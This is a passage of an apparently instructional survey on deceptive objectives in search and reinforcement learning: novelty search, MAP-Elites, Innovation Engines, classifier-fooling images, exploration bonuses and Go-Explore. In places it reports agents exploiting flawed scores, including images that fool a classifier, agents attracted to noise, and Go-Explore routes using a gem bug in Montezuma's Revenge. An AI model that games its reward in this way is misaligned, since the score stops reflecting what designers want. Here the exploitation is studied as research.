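In two papers from 2026, researchers kept the target image and tried to train better networks with gradient descent. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) changed the architecture. To score a network, they altered each non-zero weight in turn and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights for which it did.

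| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder original | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Trained, then pruned by removing similar nodes (best result) | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Trained, with three standard pruning methods | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Do and colleagues' own method removes nodes that behave much like others in the same layer and then retrains the rest. All the pruning methods left the same number of weights, so it mattered which connections remained, not just how many. The number of layers also mattered, since each image's score peaked at a certain depth and fell quickly with more or fewer layers. The measure is imperfect because a weight can also pass if it hardly affects the picture. Still, the results show that architecture matters even when the goal stays the same, although the trained networks remained far behind the originals.

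Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed what the training rewards. Their network minimises

L = L_task + λL_aux

where L_task is the error in the picture and λ sets the weight of the added term. L_aux is the error that a second, small network makes when it compresses the main network's internal activity and tries to reconstruct it. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the main network does better if it organises its activity in a regular way. The second network learns only from the parts it already reconstructs best, because otherwise it might adapt to the irregular ones.

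With this extra term, networks that drew the Butterfly had more symmetrical internal patterns. The results varied with the random seed, and the researchers judged them by eye. The networks also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Unlike potential-based shaping, this kind of guidance can change which solution is best.

Sheppard and colleagues ran a numerical test on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones. The best version reached 99% accuracy on new problems after a median of 8,000 steps, compared with 98,000 for ordinary training with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Lehman and Stanley worked on both this paper and the 2025 one, which raised the possibility that good representations require a search without a fixed goal. The new paper suggests that a well-chosen extra term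 may be enough.

### Signs that a progress measure hides the stepping stones

A designer therefore doesn't have to give up on goals. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) says that objectives can still be useful, but that reintroducing a deceptive objective into a search makes the deception worse. The designer has to find out whether a particular measure of progress is deceptive.

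The most direct way to test a progress measure is to apply it to the history of an existing solution. If the designer has saved the solution's earlier versions, as Picbreeder did, they can score each one and compare it with the other candidates available at the time. If the ancestors rank near the bottom for many generations, a search that selects by this measure would probably have discarded them. For a single run of behaviour, the designer can score each state along the reference trajectory. The refrigerator robot's distance reward would fail this test at the wall.

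If no solution is known, the designer can make the measure more accurate or give the search more time. Either should help if higher scores lead toward the goal. If scores still level off at a mediocre value and separate runs get stuck on different solutions, the measure may be failing to reward the stepping stones. A weak learning algorithm can cause the same symptoms. Giving the agent part of the solution, as Woolley and Stanley did with the Simple image, helps to identify the cause, much as starting it close to the goal does.

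Another warning sign is a score that creeps up through many small fixes while the solution keeps getting more complicated. The designer can check the solution by changing one parameter at a time. If almost every change breaks the behaviour in an unrelated way, the solution will probably be a poor starting point for anything better, even if its score is high.

The designer can also run a search that ignores the progress measure and selects candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. If this search gets closer to the real goal in the same number of attempts, following the measure is worse than ignoring it.

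## Searching for many different behaviours instead of one goal

In 2008, Lehman and Stanley introduced *novelty search*, which rewards only new behaviour. They hoped some of the new behaviours would lead to ones that solve the task. For example, if a designer rewards a two-legged robot for distance, the search may settle on the robot that falls farthest forward. Novelty search rewards any new way of falling. Once the search has found a few, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

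### How novelty search works

The designer first chooses a *behaviour description*, a list of numbers that summarises what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, this can be the coordinates where it stopped. Two robots that stop in the same corner then count as behaving the same way, however they got there.

For each new candidate x, the program finds the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past ones. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them:

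ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest neighbours. Candidates with higher novelty produce more offspring, and any candidate whose novelty is above a set threshold also goes into the archive. Without the archive, the population could move back and forth between two kinds of behaviour and earn a reward for novelty each time. The rest of the evolutionary algorithm is unchanged. The program checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only to determine when to stop.

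A robot can stop in only a limited number of places, so searching for different behaviours doesn't require trying every one of the endlessly many networks that could control it. Lehman and Stanley also used NEAT, the algorithm behind Picbreeder, which starts with small networks and so tends to find simple behaviours first.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of choosing which robots to breed from. The first used novelty, describing each robot's behaviour by where it stopped. The second used the straight-line distance to the goal at the end of the run, which made dead ends near the goal local optima. The third chose at random. Everything else was the same. The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

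| Maze | Novelty | Distance to goal | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, the distance reward was clearly better than random choice, but it needed 56,334 attempts on average, compared with 18,274 for novelty. It also produced larger networks, with 67 connections on average, compared with 25 for novelty. In the hard maze, the distance reward was no better than random choice.

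Removing two outer walls made novelty search fail in 95% of runs. The robot could leave the maze and stop anywhere in the empty space outside. Leaving at a slightly different angle produced a new stopping place, so the search could keep earning rewards without learning to get around walls. Novelty search did much worse than in the enclosed maze, but no worse than the distance reward, which also failed in almost every run.

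The archive doesn't have to grow forever. When Lehman and Stanley limited it to the 250 most recent entries, novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, in about the same number of attempts as with an unlimited archive. They also tested novelty search on a much harder control problem, making a simulated two-legged robot walk. Its robots walked significantly farther than those from a search that rewarded progress.

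### The behaviour description decides what the search finds

The corridor shows why the choice of description matters. Suppose each candidate is a fixed list of ten moves, and a run stops early if it reaches either end. The archive contains three runs that reached the left end after 2, 4 and 6 steps. The program scores two new runs, each against its two nearest neighbours in the archive.

| New run | Novelty by final position | Novelty by number of steps |
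|---|---|---|
| Reaches the left end after 10 steps | 0 | 5 |
| Is at position 6 after 10 steps | 6 | 5 |

If each run is described by its final position, only the run that reached position 6 is new. Ten moves from position 2 allow just seven final positions, and one of them is the right end, so a search that keeps finding new ones must get there. If each run is described by its number of steps, both runs look equally new. Runs that end on the left can produce all five possible values (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10), so the search could run out of new behaviours without going near the right end.

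Lehman and Stanley varied how they described a robot's behaviour in the enclosed hard maze. Recording its position 200 times during the run, for a total of 400 numbers, didn't significantly slow the search. They also divided the maze into squares and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. This made little difference until the grid was very coarse. In the worst case, a four-by-four grid that distinguished only 16 behaviours, the search took 117,107 attempts on average, about three times as many as with exact positions.

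Using the distance to the goal as the description did much more harm, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. A dead end and a place on the correct route can be equally far from the goal, so once the search has found the dead end, the place on the route no longer counts as new. A coarse grid groups only places that are close together, so it usually keeps the stepping stones distinct.

The result with 400 numbers came from an enclosed maze. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) warns that when many behaviours are possible, novelty search can spend most of its effort in regions that never lead to good solutions. This happened when the robot was able to leave the maze.

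Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, tested two descriptions of a robot's behaviour in larger mazes with several routes to the goal. One recorded where the robot stopped, and the other recorded whether it mostly faced north, east, south or west during each fifth of the run. The second description allows 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and a robot could produce all of them without reaching the goal.

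Each search ran 20 times, with a million attempts per run in the two harder mazes. A search that rewarded nearness to the goal made less progress than every method that used the stopping place, but more than every method that used only the facing direction. In the hardest maze, just one of the direction-only methods found any solutions, and it found two across its 20 runs.

To escape a deceptive reward by ignoring the goal, the designer therefore also needs a description of behaviour in which new behaviours eventually include the solution. Choosing one takes some knowledge of the task. Pugh and colleagues suggest two signs of a good description: candidates with the same description score about equally well on the task, and similar descriptions have similar best scores. They recommend testing a description by running plain novelty search with it. If this does no better than following the goal,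 the designer should look for another description.

### Keeping the best solution of each kind

Novelty search does not reward improving a behaviour it has already found. *Quality diversity* algorithms search both for new kinds of behaviour and for the best example of each kind. The earliest of these, novelty search with local competition, rewards a candidate for being new and for outperforming others that behave similarly.

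MAP-Elites is a simpler method, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in full. The designer chooses a performance score and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges creates a grid of cells, also called niches. The program then works as follows:

1. Generate some random candidates and keep the best one in each cell.
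2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a randomly altered copy of the candidate in it.
3. Measure the copy's performance and features, which determine its cell.
4. Keep the copy if that cell is empty or if it performs better than the current occupant, which it then replaces. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until time runs out.

Clune illustrates this in slides from 2019 with a robot of height 4 and weight 7. An altered copy with height 2 and weight 7 belongs in a different cell, so it doesn't compete with its parent. Even a slow robot can therefore survive and produce offspring, as long as no faster robot of the same height and weight is found.

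MAP-Elites needs no separate population, and it compares each new candidate only with the occupant of its cell instead of searching for its nearest neighbours. But the number of cells grows quickly with the number of features. If Pugh and colleagues had combined their 1,024 facing directions with a 32-by-32 grid of stopping places, they would have had more than a million cells. Instead, they kept a separate grid for each description and let the same candidate enter either or both.

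Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns in an eight-pixel image. Their grid sorted networks by connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites found better and more varied networks than random sampling, novelty search with local competition or an ordinary evolutionary search for performance. On average, its best network also outperformed the ordinary search's best, even though the ordinary search aimed only to find a single good network. Mouret and Clune think this is because the task is deceptive. They described these results as preliminary and planned to repeat the experiments.

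A full grid doesn't guarantee good solutions. When Pugh and colleagues ran MAP-Elites in their easiest maze, with cells defined by the directions the robots faced, three of the 20 runs filled every cell but scored far below the others. The worst reached 421,000 of a possible 1,024,000 points because many of its robots never left the main trap. MAP-Elites discards worse solutions, so it can get stuck when every route to a better solution in a cell passes through them.

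Pugh and colleagues therefore gave each cell a second slot, which a worse candidate had a 30% chance of entering. When candidates were described by where they stopped, this variant made significantly more progress than standard MAP-Elites in both harder mazes. Novelty search with local competition did at least as well in those mazes as plain novelty search, so a designer can bring the goal back into the search without losing the benefit of variety.

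Other researchers have looked for a better balance between exploring and improving. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) found that rewarding surprise as well as novelty, along with local competition, solved mazes faster and more reliably. Fontaine and Nikolaidis's (2022) method, CMA-MAE, replaces an earlier variant of MAP-Elites that tended to shift from the objective to exploration too soon. The earlier variant also struggled where the objective was flat, as it is with a sparse reward.

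It is less clear that quality diversity is the best way to deal with deception. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023) notes that most studies compare these algorithms with a search for a single objective, and few compare them with methods that pursue several objectives or look for several good solutions at once. The maze results show that searching for variety works better than following one misleading measure, but that is a fairly weak baseline.

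The variety can be useful in itself, however. Clune describes a six-legged robot for which MAP-Elites built a collection of about 13,000 ways of walking, sorted by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. This took 40 million attempts in simulation, but the designer only had to do it once. When the robot was damaged, it needed less than two minutes to try a few very different gaits from the collection and find one that worked.

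### Goal switching

In MAP-Elites, the best candidate in one cell can descend from candidates in other cells. Researchers call this *goal switching*, because a solution kept for one purpose becomes the starting point for another. Goal switching can't happen if a designer searches separately for the fastest tall robot and the fastest short robot.

Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of networks in their pattern-recognition task. Most networks had parents in the same region of the grid, and none of those sampled had a parent more than halfway across the grid. But the lineages of four randomly chosen networks often passed through many regions, so a search confined to one region would have missed those routes.

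A lineage that wanders may not have needed to, so a better test is whether a shared search finds better solutions than separate ones. Gaier and colleagues recreated Picbreeder images with MAP-Elites, so its success there is related evidence. *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) also evolved images, but judged them on 14 objectives and kept the best candidates for different subsets of these. With as few as 50 candidates, it outperformed a simple single-objective search. Its success depended on parents producing offspring that were best for a different subset.

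Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tested goal switching more directly in 2015 with a system called the Innovation Engine.

### An image classifier as the list of niches

Nguyen and colleagues designed the Innovation Engine to address a weakness of novelty search. A program that measures an image's novelty by comparing pixels can earn rewards forever by producing new patterns of random noise. They wanted the program to look for new kinds of image instead, so they used a neural network that sorts pictures into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

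In *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, Lehman, Risi and Clune explain that each category was a MAP-Elites niche. The same kind of pattern-producing network as in Picbreeder generated the images, and an image's score in a niche was the classifier's confidence that it belonged to that category. If an altered copy of the best "banana" scored higher as a "basketball" than any earlier image, it became the best "basketball".

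Many of the resulting images resembled creative pictures of real objects. Nguyen and colleagues entered the work in a competitive university art show, where it won an award.

To test goal switching, they compared this shared search with a separate search for each category. Mouret and Clune report that the shared search produced higher-performing images in each category, as one would expect if images from other categories made good stepping stones.

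However, the shared search also has an advantage that doesn't depend on long chains of descent. The classifier scores every image in all 1,000 categories at once, so each image is a candidate for all of them. If a random image in the first generation looks a little like a basketball, the shared search can use it immediately, while a separate search for bananas would discard it. To find out how much goal switching itself contributes, a researcher could score every image in all categories but let each category breed only from its own line of descent.

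### Images that fool the classifier

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) used nearly the same system to show something less encouraging in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They again ran MAP-Elites with the 1,000 ImageNet categories as niches and the classifier's confidence as the score. The classifier was AlexNet, a well-known network trained on 1.3 million photographs. This time they concentrated on images that people couldn't recognise.

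When the program changed pixels independently, the images looked like television static. After 20,000 generations, the classifier's median confidence across categories was 21.59%, but 45 categories had images that it labelled with at least 99% confidence. When the program used pattern-producing networks instead, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs. Many of these images scored above 99.99%, yet a person who wasn't told the category wouldn't have guessed it.

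The images contained features of the categories the classifier assigned them to. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" combined orange with the blue of water. A search for high confidence only has to produce the features that separate one category from the others, not arrange them into a whole object. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some copies of a repeated feature from an image, the classifier's confidence usually fell slightly, so the repetition had often raised the score.

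The search did worst on cats and dogs. ImageNet has many pictures of them, which may have made the classifier harder to fool. It also treats many breeds as separate categories, and the confidences for all categories must add up to 100%, so an image that looks like several breeds can't get a high score for any of them.

The two papers therefore differ more in which images they examined than in method. The Innovation Engine showed that maximising a classifier's confidence can produce recognisable pictures, but the fooling experiment showed that it often doesn't, and that a designer can't tell from the score alone which has happened.

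### Do the two papers agree about goal switching?

A remark in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* seems to contradict the Innovation Engine comparison. Nguyen and colleagues write that using MAP-Elites instead of evolving images for one category at a time didn't affect their results, but they give no data for this.

The two findings may be compatible. The main result of the fooling experiment was that a search can find unrecognisable images with high confidence scores. Single-category searches could confirm that even if their average scores were lower. Nguyen and colleagues also call MAP-Elites the more computationally efficient method, so the separate searches may have reached similar images using more total computation. In that case, goal switching reduced the computation needed, but the searches could have succeeded without it.

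If the separate searches matched MAP-Elites in every category with the same total number of attempts, the findings would conflict, and images from other categories would seem to be of little use as stepping stones, at least for that classifier. The published comparison is better evidence than a remark without data, so on balance the evidence still favours goal switching. But this evidence concerns efficiency on this task, and it doesn't show that a direct search would have failed, as the distance reward did in the hard maze.

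The comparison also used the classifier's confidence to measure image quality, although the fooling experiment showed that higher confidence doesn't have to mean a better picture. Goal switching could therefore help a search find flaws in the classifier as well as good images. To rule this out, people would have to judge the images from both kinds of search without knowing which search produced each one.

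### When the measure of novelty or quality is learned

Replacing a hand-written score with a trained network doesn't prevent reward hacking. Like the CoastRunners score, the classifier's confidence usually matched what the designer wanted, until a search found cases where it didn't. Searching for variety can make this worse, because a collection with 1,000 niches gives the search 1,000 different scores to exploit.

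Adding a second classifier only partly solves the problem of fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images using one network and then showed them to another. Some images fooled only the original network, but both networks classified others with at least 99.99% confidence. The researchers also retrained networks to put the fooling images in a separate category. With networks that recognise handwritten digits, they could always evolve new images that fooled the retrained network, even after many rounds of retraining.

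A more promising approach is to make the search satisfy the classifier in several ways at once. When Lehman and colleagues extended the Innovation Engine to three-dimensional objects, they showed the classifier six views of each object and multiplied the confidences. An object that scored 99% from five sides and 10% from the sixth would get less than 10% overall. They also found a link between the classifier's confidence and people's ability to recognise the objects, so the score was a useful but imperfect guide.

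Lehman and colleagues still had to account for biases in the classifier. Photographs of fish usually contain water, so a classifier might recognise a fish only against a blue background. The researchers let the background colour evolve along with the object so that an image could meet this requirement without changing the object's shape. To help with dog breeds, they added broader niches such as "dog", whose score was the sum of the scores for all the breeds. This allowed an image to evolve into a general dog before it evolved into a specific breed such as a pug.

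The number of filled niches can be misleading too. Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues, in *Towards Sound Innovation Engines Using Pattern-Producing Networks and Audio Graphs*, evolved half-second sounds, using the 521 categories of a sound classifier as niches. When a sound could enter every niche where it beat the occupant, the first sound filled all 521, because the classifier gives any sound some score in every category. When a sound could enter only the niche where it scored highest, an average of 57.4% of the niches were full at the end. The total score was also lower, but empty niches add nothing to it, so this doesn't show that the sounds were worse.

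Recent work also lets a trained network define the space of behaviours. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) describes GAME, a method that evolves strategies for both sides of a game. A vision model turns what happens in the game into a long list of numbers, which the algorithm uses as the behaviour description, so the designer doesn't have to choose features by hand. This description has too many dimensions for a fixed grid, so the archive grows as the search finds new behaviours. But if the numbers change a lot when nothing important in the game has changed, the archive could fill up with behaviours that differ only in ways that don't matter, much as the open maze let robots keep finding new stopping places.

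Standard MAP-Elites discards an altered copy that performs exactly as well as the current occupant of its cell. In the GAME experiments, keeping such copies as stepping stones seemed necessary to reach the highest performance, which fits the benefit Pugh and colleagues got from a second place in each cell. *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites* (Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues, 2025) draws the course of a search as a network to show which intermediate solutions connect others.

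In Digital Red Queen, language models write small programs that fight for control of a virtual computer's memory. Each new program competes against all the earlier winners, and MAP-Elites keeps a variety of candidates in each round. The result of a fight is harder to fake than a classifier's confidence, because the fight itself decides the score. When a task offers no such test, the designer should have people examine a sample from every part of the archive, including the highest-scoring candidates, which are the most likely to exploit the measure.

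## Rewarding new states and returning to promising ones

Novelty search scores a whole run by how much its outcome differs from earlier ones. A reinforcement learning agent receives a reward on every step, so a designer can also reward it for novelty as it goes along. A reward that the agent computes for itself in this way is called an *intrinsic reward*, or exploration bonus. In the notation of *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), the agent trains on

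r = e + βi

where e is the task reward, i is the intrinsic reward and β sets the size of the bonus.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. If N(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the current one, the agent receives

β / √N(s)

The bonus uses a square root because uncertainty about an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus is therefore largest where the agent's estimates are least reliable. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that a bonus of β/N, or any other bonus that small, fades too quickly to guarantee nearly optimal behaviour.

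With β = 1, the bonus for visiting a state is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. Suppose the corridor agent has walked straight to the left end 100 times. Another such walk returns about 1.14, including the task reward. Stepping right into positions 3 and 4, which it has never visited, returns 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. If the agent happens to step right, it is now rewarded for continuing.

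Counting doesn't work directly in a video game, where almost every screen differs slightly from all earlier ones. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate from a density model, a program that learns how likely each screen is. If the model gives a screen probability ρ before the agent sees it and ρ′ afterwards, its *pseudo-count* is

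N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For example, if the current screen matches 10 of the 100 seen so far, ρ is 10/100 and ρ′ is 11/101, which gives a pseudo-count of exactly 10. A good model gives a new screen a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles familiar ones. With this bonus, an agent learned to reach 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

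### Rewarding prediction errors

Another approach is to have the agent predict something and reward it for being wrong. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used two neural networks. One, f, has random weights that never change, and turns each screen x into a list of numbers. The other, f̂, trains on the screens the agent has seen and tries to produce the same numbers. The bonus is its squared error:

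i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers have no meaning, but a neural network usually makes smaller errors on inputs similar to those it has trained on. A large error is therefore a sign that the screen is unfamiliar.

An agent trained only on this bonus, called RND, found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained on both RND and the game's own rewards averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO alone and 4,753 for an average human player.

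Burda and colleagues also let the agent count bonuses it could earn after a "game over". Otherwise the agent would lose all its future bonuses by dying, which might make it too cautious to try a dangerous jump. They didn't do this for the game's rewards, because the agent could then collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

RND rarely finished the first level because the game's rewards are deceptive there. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key opens one door. The agent has to save two keys for the final pair of doors, but opening easier doors earns points immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points.

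### Attraction to noise

An agent's predictions can also be wrong because the outcome is random. If the agent gets a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, a television showing static will give it a bonus forever. Suppose a television at the start of the corridor gives a bonus of c on every step. Watching it forever has a return of c/(1 − 0.95) = 20c, which is more than the 6.30 for walking to the right end if c is above about 0.32.

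*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested agents in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the goal. Without a bonus, agents never found the goal, while agents with a prediction-error bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel. Learning became much slower, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

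The same thing happens in games without a television. Burda and colleagues trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge by rewarding it for errors in predicting what came next. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points. They had used *sticky actions*, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose, so at the boundary between rooms the agent could never reliably predict which room it would be in after the next step.

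A designer can recognise this problem when the bonus stays high but the agent stops reaching new places. RND avoids the version with two rooms because the correct answer for a given screen is always the same. But once RND agents had collected all the rewards they could get reliably, they still often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because dangerous moments were rare in their experience.

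Designers can also reward *learning progress*, the fall in prediction error after a new observation. Static gives no lasting progress because the agent can't learn to predict it. The idea dates from 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). Burda and colleagues considered that existing versions required too much computation to use at scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a newer version that made progress in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

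### Losing a promising area

A bonus that fades properly can cause a different problem, which Ecoffet and colleagues call *detachment*. For example, an agent that starts between two mazes might explore half of the west maze, then happen to enter the east maze and explore all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze would still give a large bonus, but the agent has already used up the bonuses that would lead it back there. Its neural network may also no longer be able to reproduce the route.

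If the route has 50 steps and the agent has visited each state 10,000 times, each state gives a bonus of 0.01 with β = 1. The first new state gives a bonus of 1, but discounting with γ = 0.95 reduces this to about 0.08 at the start of the route. This estimate assumes the agent knows the new state is there. Letting old bonuses grow back may not help, because the agent can again leave one maze for the other.

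During training, detachment makes the bonus fall almost to zero wherever the agent goes, the opposite of what happens with attraction to noise. Exploration stops, and a log of visited states shows places that the agent reached a few times early on and never returned to.

### Failing to get back

Even if a promising state still pays a large bonus, the agent's own random actions can stop it from getting there. Ecoffet and colleagues call this *derailment*. If each step has a 5% chance of a wrong action, and one wrong action ruins the attempt, the agent completes a 100-step path with probability

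0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6% of the time. Reducing the chance of a wrong action to 1% raises this to 37%, but the agent then explores very little when it arrives. In its first ten steps beyond the path, it has less than a 10% chance of taking even one random action.

The agent should therefore act almost without randomness in familiar states and explore a lot once it reaches the edge of them. A neural network might learn to do this by itself, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that networks are often overconfident in situations they have never seen. A designer can look for derailment by comparing visit counts along a path. If the agent often reaches one state but rarely reaches the next, and the bonus for the next state remains high, the agent probably can't repeat the step between them.

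### When a bonus changes the best policy

With the television in the corridor, the agent's best policy under the combined reward is to stay and watch. A count bonus is safer in the long run because it fades, but until then the agent may learn to seek new states instead of doing the task. Bahrpeyma treats intrinsic rewards as shaping that changes during training, which the original guarantee for fixed potentials doesn't cover.

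Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, proposed a way to convert these rewards into potential-based form. The agent receives its bonuses as usual during the run, but *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* explains that the method in effect takes them all back on the last step. For a run of T steps with bonuses i₁, i₂ and so on, the discounted total comes to zero if the final deduction is

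(i₁ + γi₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²i_{T−1}) / γᵀ⁻¹

With this conversion, an agent that watches television until the run ends gains nothing from watching. In two small grid tasks, the conversion kept agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes made learning faster.

The guarantee holds only if runs end and bonuses don't depend on the agent's later actions. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) later generalises the method and claims that an agent that has reached an optimal policy can't "hack" the converted reward. But the deduction can be very large. With γ = 0.95, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 100-step run leads to a deduction of about 160 on the last. Once the agent has learned to expect the deduction, the bonus no longer gives it a reason to explore. As with other potentials, any benefit has to come earlier, while the agent's estimates are still wrong.

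### The Go-Explore algorithm

Go-Explore deals with detachment and derailment by keeping an archive of the places it has reached. Each place is a *cell*, a group of similar states that the algorithm treats as one. In the exploration phase, it repeats four steps:

1. **Choose a cell.** Cells with few visits are more likely to be chosen. In the main Atari experiments, a cell's weight was 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of exploration steps in which the algorithm had visited it.
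2. **Return without exploring.** The quickest way is to load a saved state of the simulator.
3. **Explore from there.** In the Atari experiments, this meant taking random actions for a short time, without a neural network.
4. **Update the archive.** The algorithm adds every new cell, along with the route, the score and the simulator state. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old entry.

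When the exploration phase is over, the designer trains a policy on the best runs.

In the corridor, suppose the algorithm always returned to the rightmost position and took one random step. Half of these steps would reach a new position, so it would get to the right end after about 20 attempts. The actual rule also selects other cells, but the reward at the left end never makes the algorithm discard the positions on the right.

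Go-Explore keeps an archive like that of MAP-Elites, but it continues from the exact state where an earlier run stopped. MAP-Elites alters a controller and runs it again from the beginning, so a small change can spoil the early part of a long run.

The exploration phase produces a fixed list of actions, which a single unexpected event can ruin. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore used the "backward algorithm" to train a neural network in a game with randomness. The algorithm places the agent near the end of a recorded run and trains it with PPO until it scores as well as the recording. The algorithm then moves the starting point earlier and repeats the training, until the agent can play from the beginning. The network doesn't have to copy the recording, so it can learn to do better. In the 2019 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, training on one recording worked only 40% of the time, so the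 researchers switched to ten.

In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level, the highest-scoring route exploited a bug that let the player stay in a treasure room and keep collecting gems. The researchers excluded recordings of those routes before training the policy.

### Results on Atari games and a robot arm

In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues reported results on 11 Atari games that were known to be hard to explore or that algorithms still played worse than the average human. They tested the policies with sticky actions.

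| Game | Go-Explore | Best earlier result | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 197,376 | 1,383 | 2,630 |
| Bowling | 260 | 69 | 160 |
| Centipede | 1,422,628 | 10,166 | 12,017 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 30 |
| Gravitar | 7,588 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 95,756 | 26,364 | 69,571 |
| Skiing | −3,660 | −10,386 | −4,336 |
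| Solaris | 19,671 | 3,282 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 2,281 | 1,916 | 1,187 |

Go-Explore beat the average human in every game, though only narrowly in Pitfall. The earlier results exclude Agent57, which also passed human performance across the Atari games around the same time, because most of its tests had no randomness.

Reaching these scores took about 30 billion frames, or roughly 16 years of play at normal speed. Other large systems of the time used similar amounts.

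The researchers also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The only reward was for putting the object on the correct shelf. PPO received no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore's exploration phase quickly found a solution for every shelf, and the policies trained on its runs succeeded in 99% of trials.

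An agent with a count bonus also failed, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore and trained for 100 times as many frames as Go-Explore's exploration phase. Visit counts suggest that derailment was the cause. In all 20 runs analysed, the arm touched the object and at some point had it between its grippers. But in 18 of them, it touched the object at least ten times as often as it got it between its grippers, even though getting it there often brought one of the highest bonuses.

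### The dispute over resets

The first Go-Explore results led to an argument about what counts as solving a game. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) reported scores above two million. But Go-Explore had explored a game without randomness and reloaded saved states, while RND had trained with sticky actions throughout. Go-Explore's tests were also easier, since the only randomness was a short delay of varying length at the start.

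Lehman and colleagues agreed that the final policy should handle randomness. When they trained and tested the policy with sticky actions, the version without game-specific knowledge averaged 33,836 points in Montezuma's Revenge, close to its original 35,410. The version with game-specific knowledge fell from 469,209 to 281,264, still far above earlier results.

They disagreed that exploration must always include randomness. Engineers already train most robots in simulators, which they can usually reset and make deterministic. They argued that if the final robot reliably finds survivors, it doesn't matter how training found the solution. They proposed separate benchmarks for tasks with randomness only in testing and those with randomness in training too, and acknowledged that RND held the record for the second, harder kind.

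This is a good answer for a designer who has a simulator, but it doesn't make the scores directly comparable. Resets can also lead to the wrong solution. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a safe overpass some distance away. Because Go-Explore saves its progress after every lucky step, it would probably find a way straight through the traffic. This route is shorter, so it would replace the overpass route in the archive, even though no policy could follow it reliably.

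The 2021 paper included a version that doesn't need resets. It trains a policy to reach a given cell by following the best known route through intermediate cells. If the agent takes too long to reach the next cell, its actions become more random. Training used sticky actions throughout, and the agent would be less likely to choose the highway because it would have to repeat the crossing in new traffic each time.

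With hand-defined cells, it averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 in Pitfall after 10 billion. Go-Explore with resets and hand-defined cells had scored over 1.7 million and 102,571, so resets make a big difference. But an agent with a count bonus based on the same kind of knowledge scored only 12,240 in Montezuma's Revenge, which suggests that returning before exploring helps even without resets.

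### Hard exploration in 2025 and 2026

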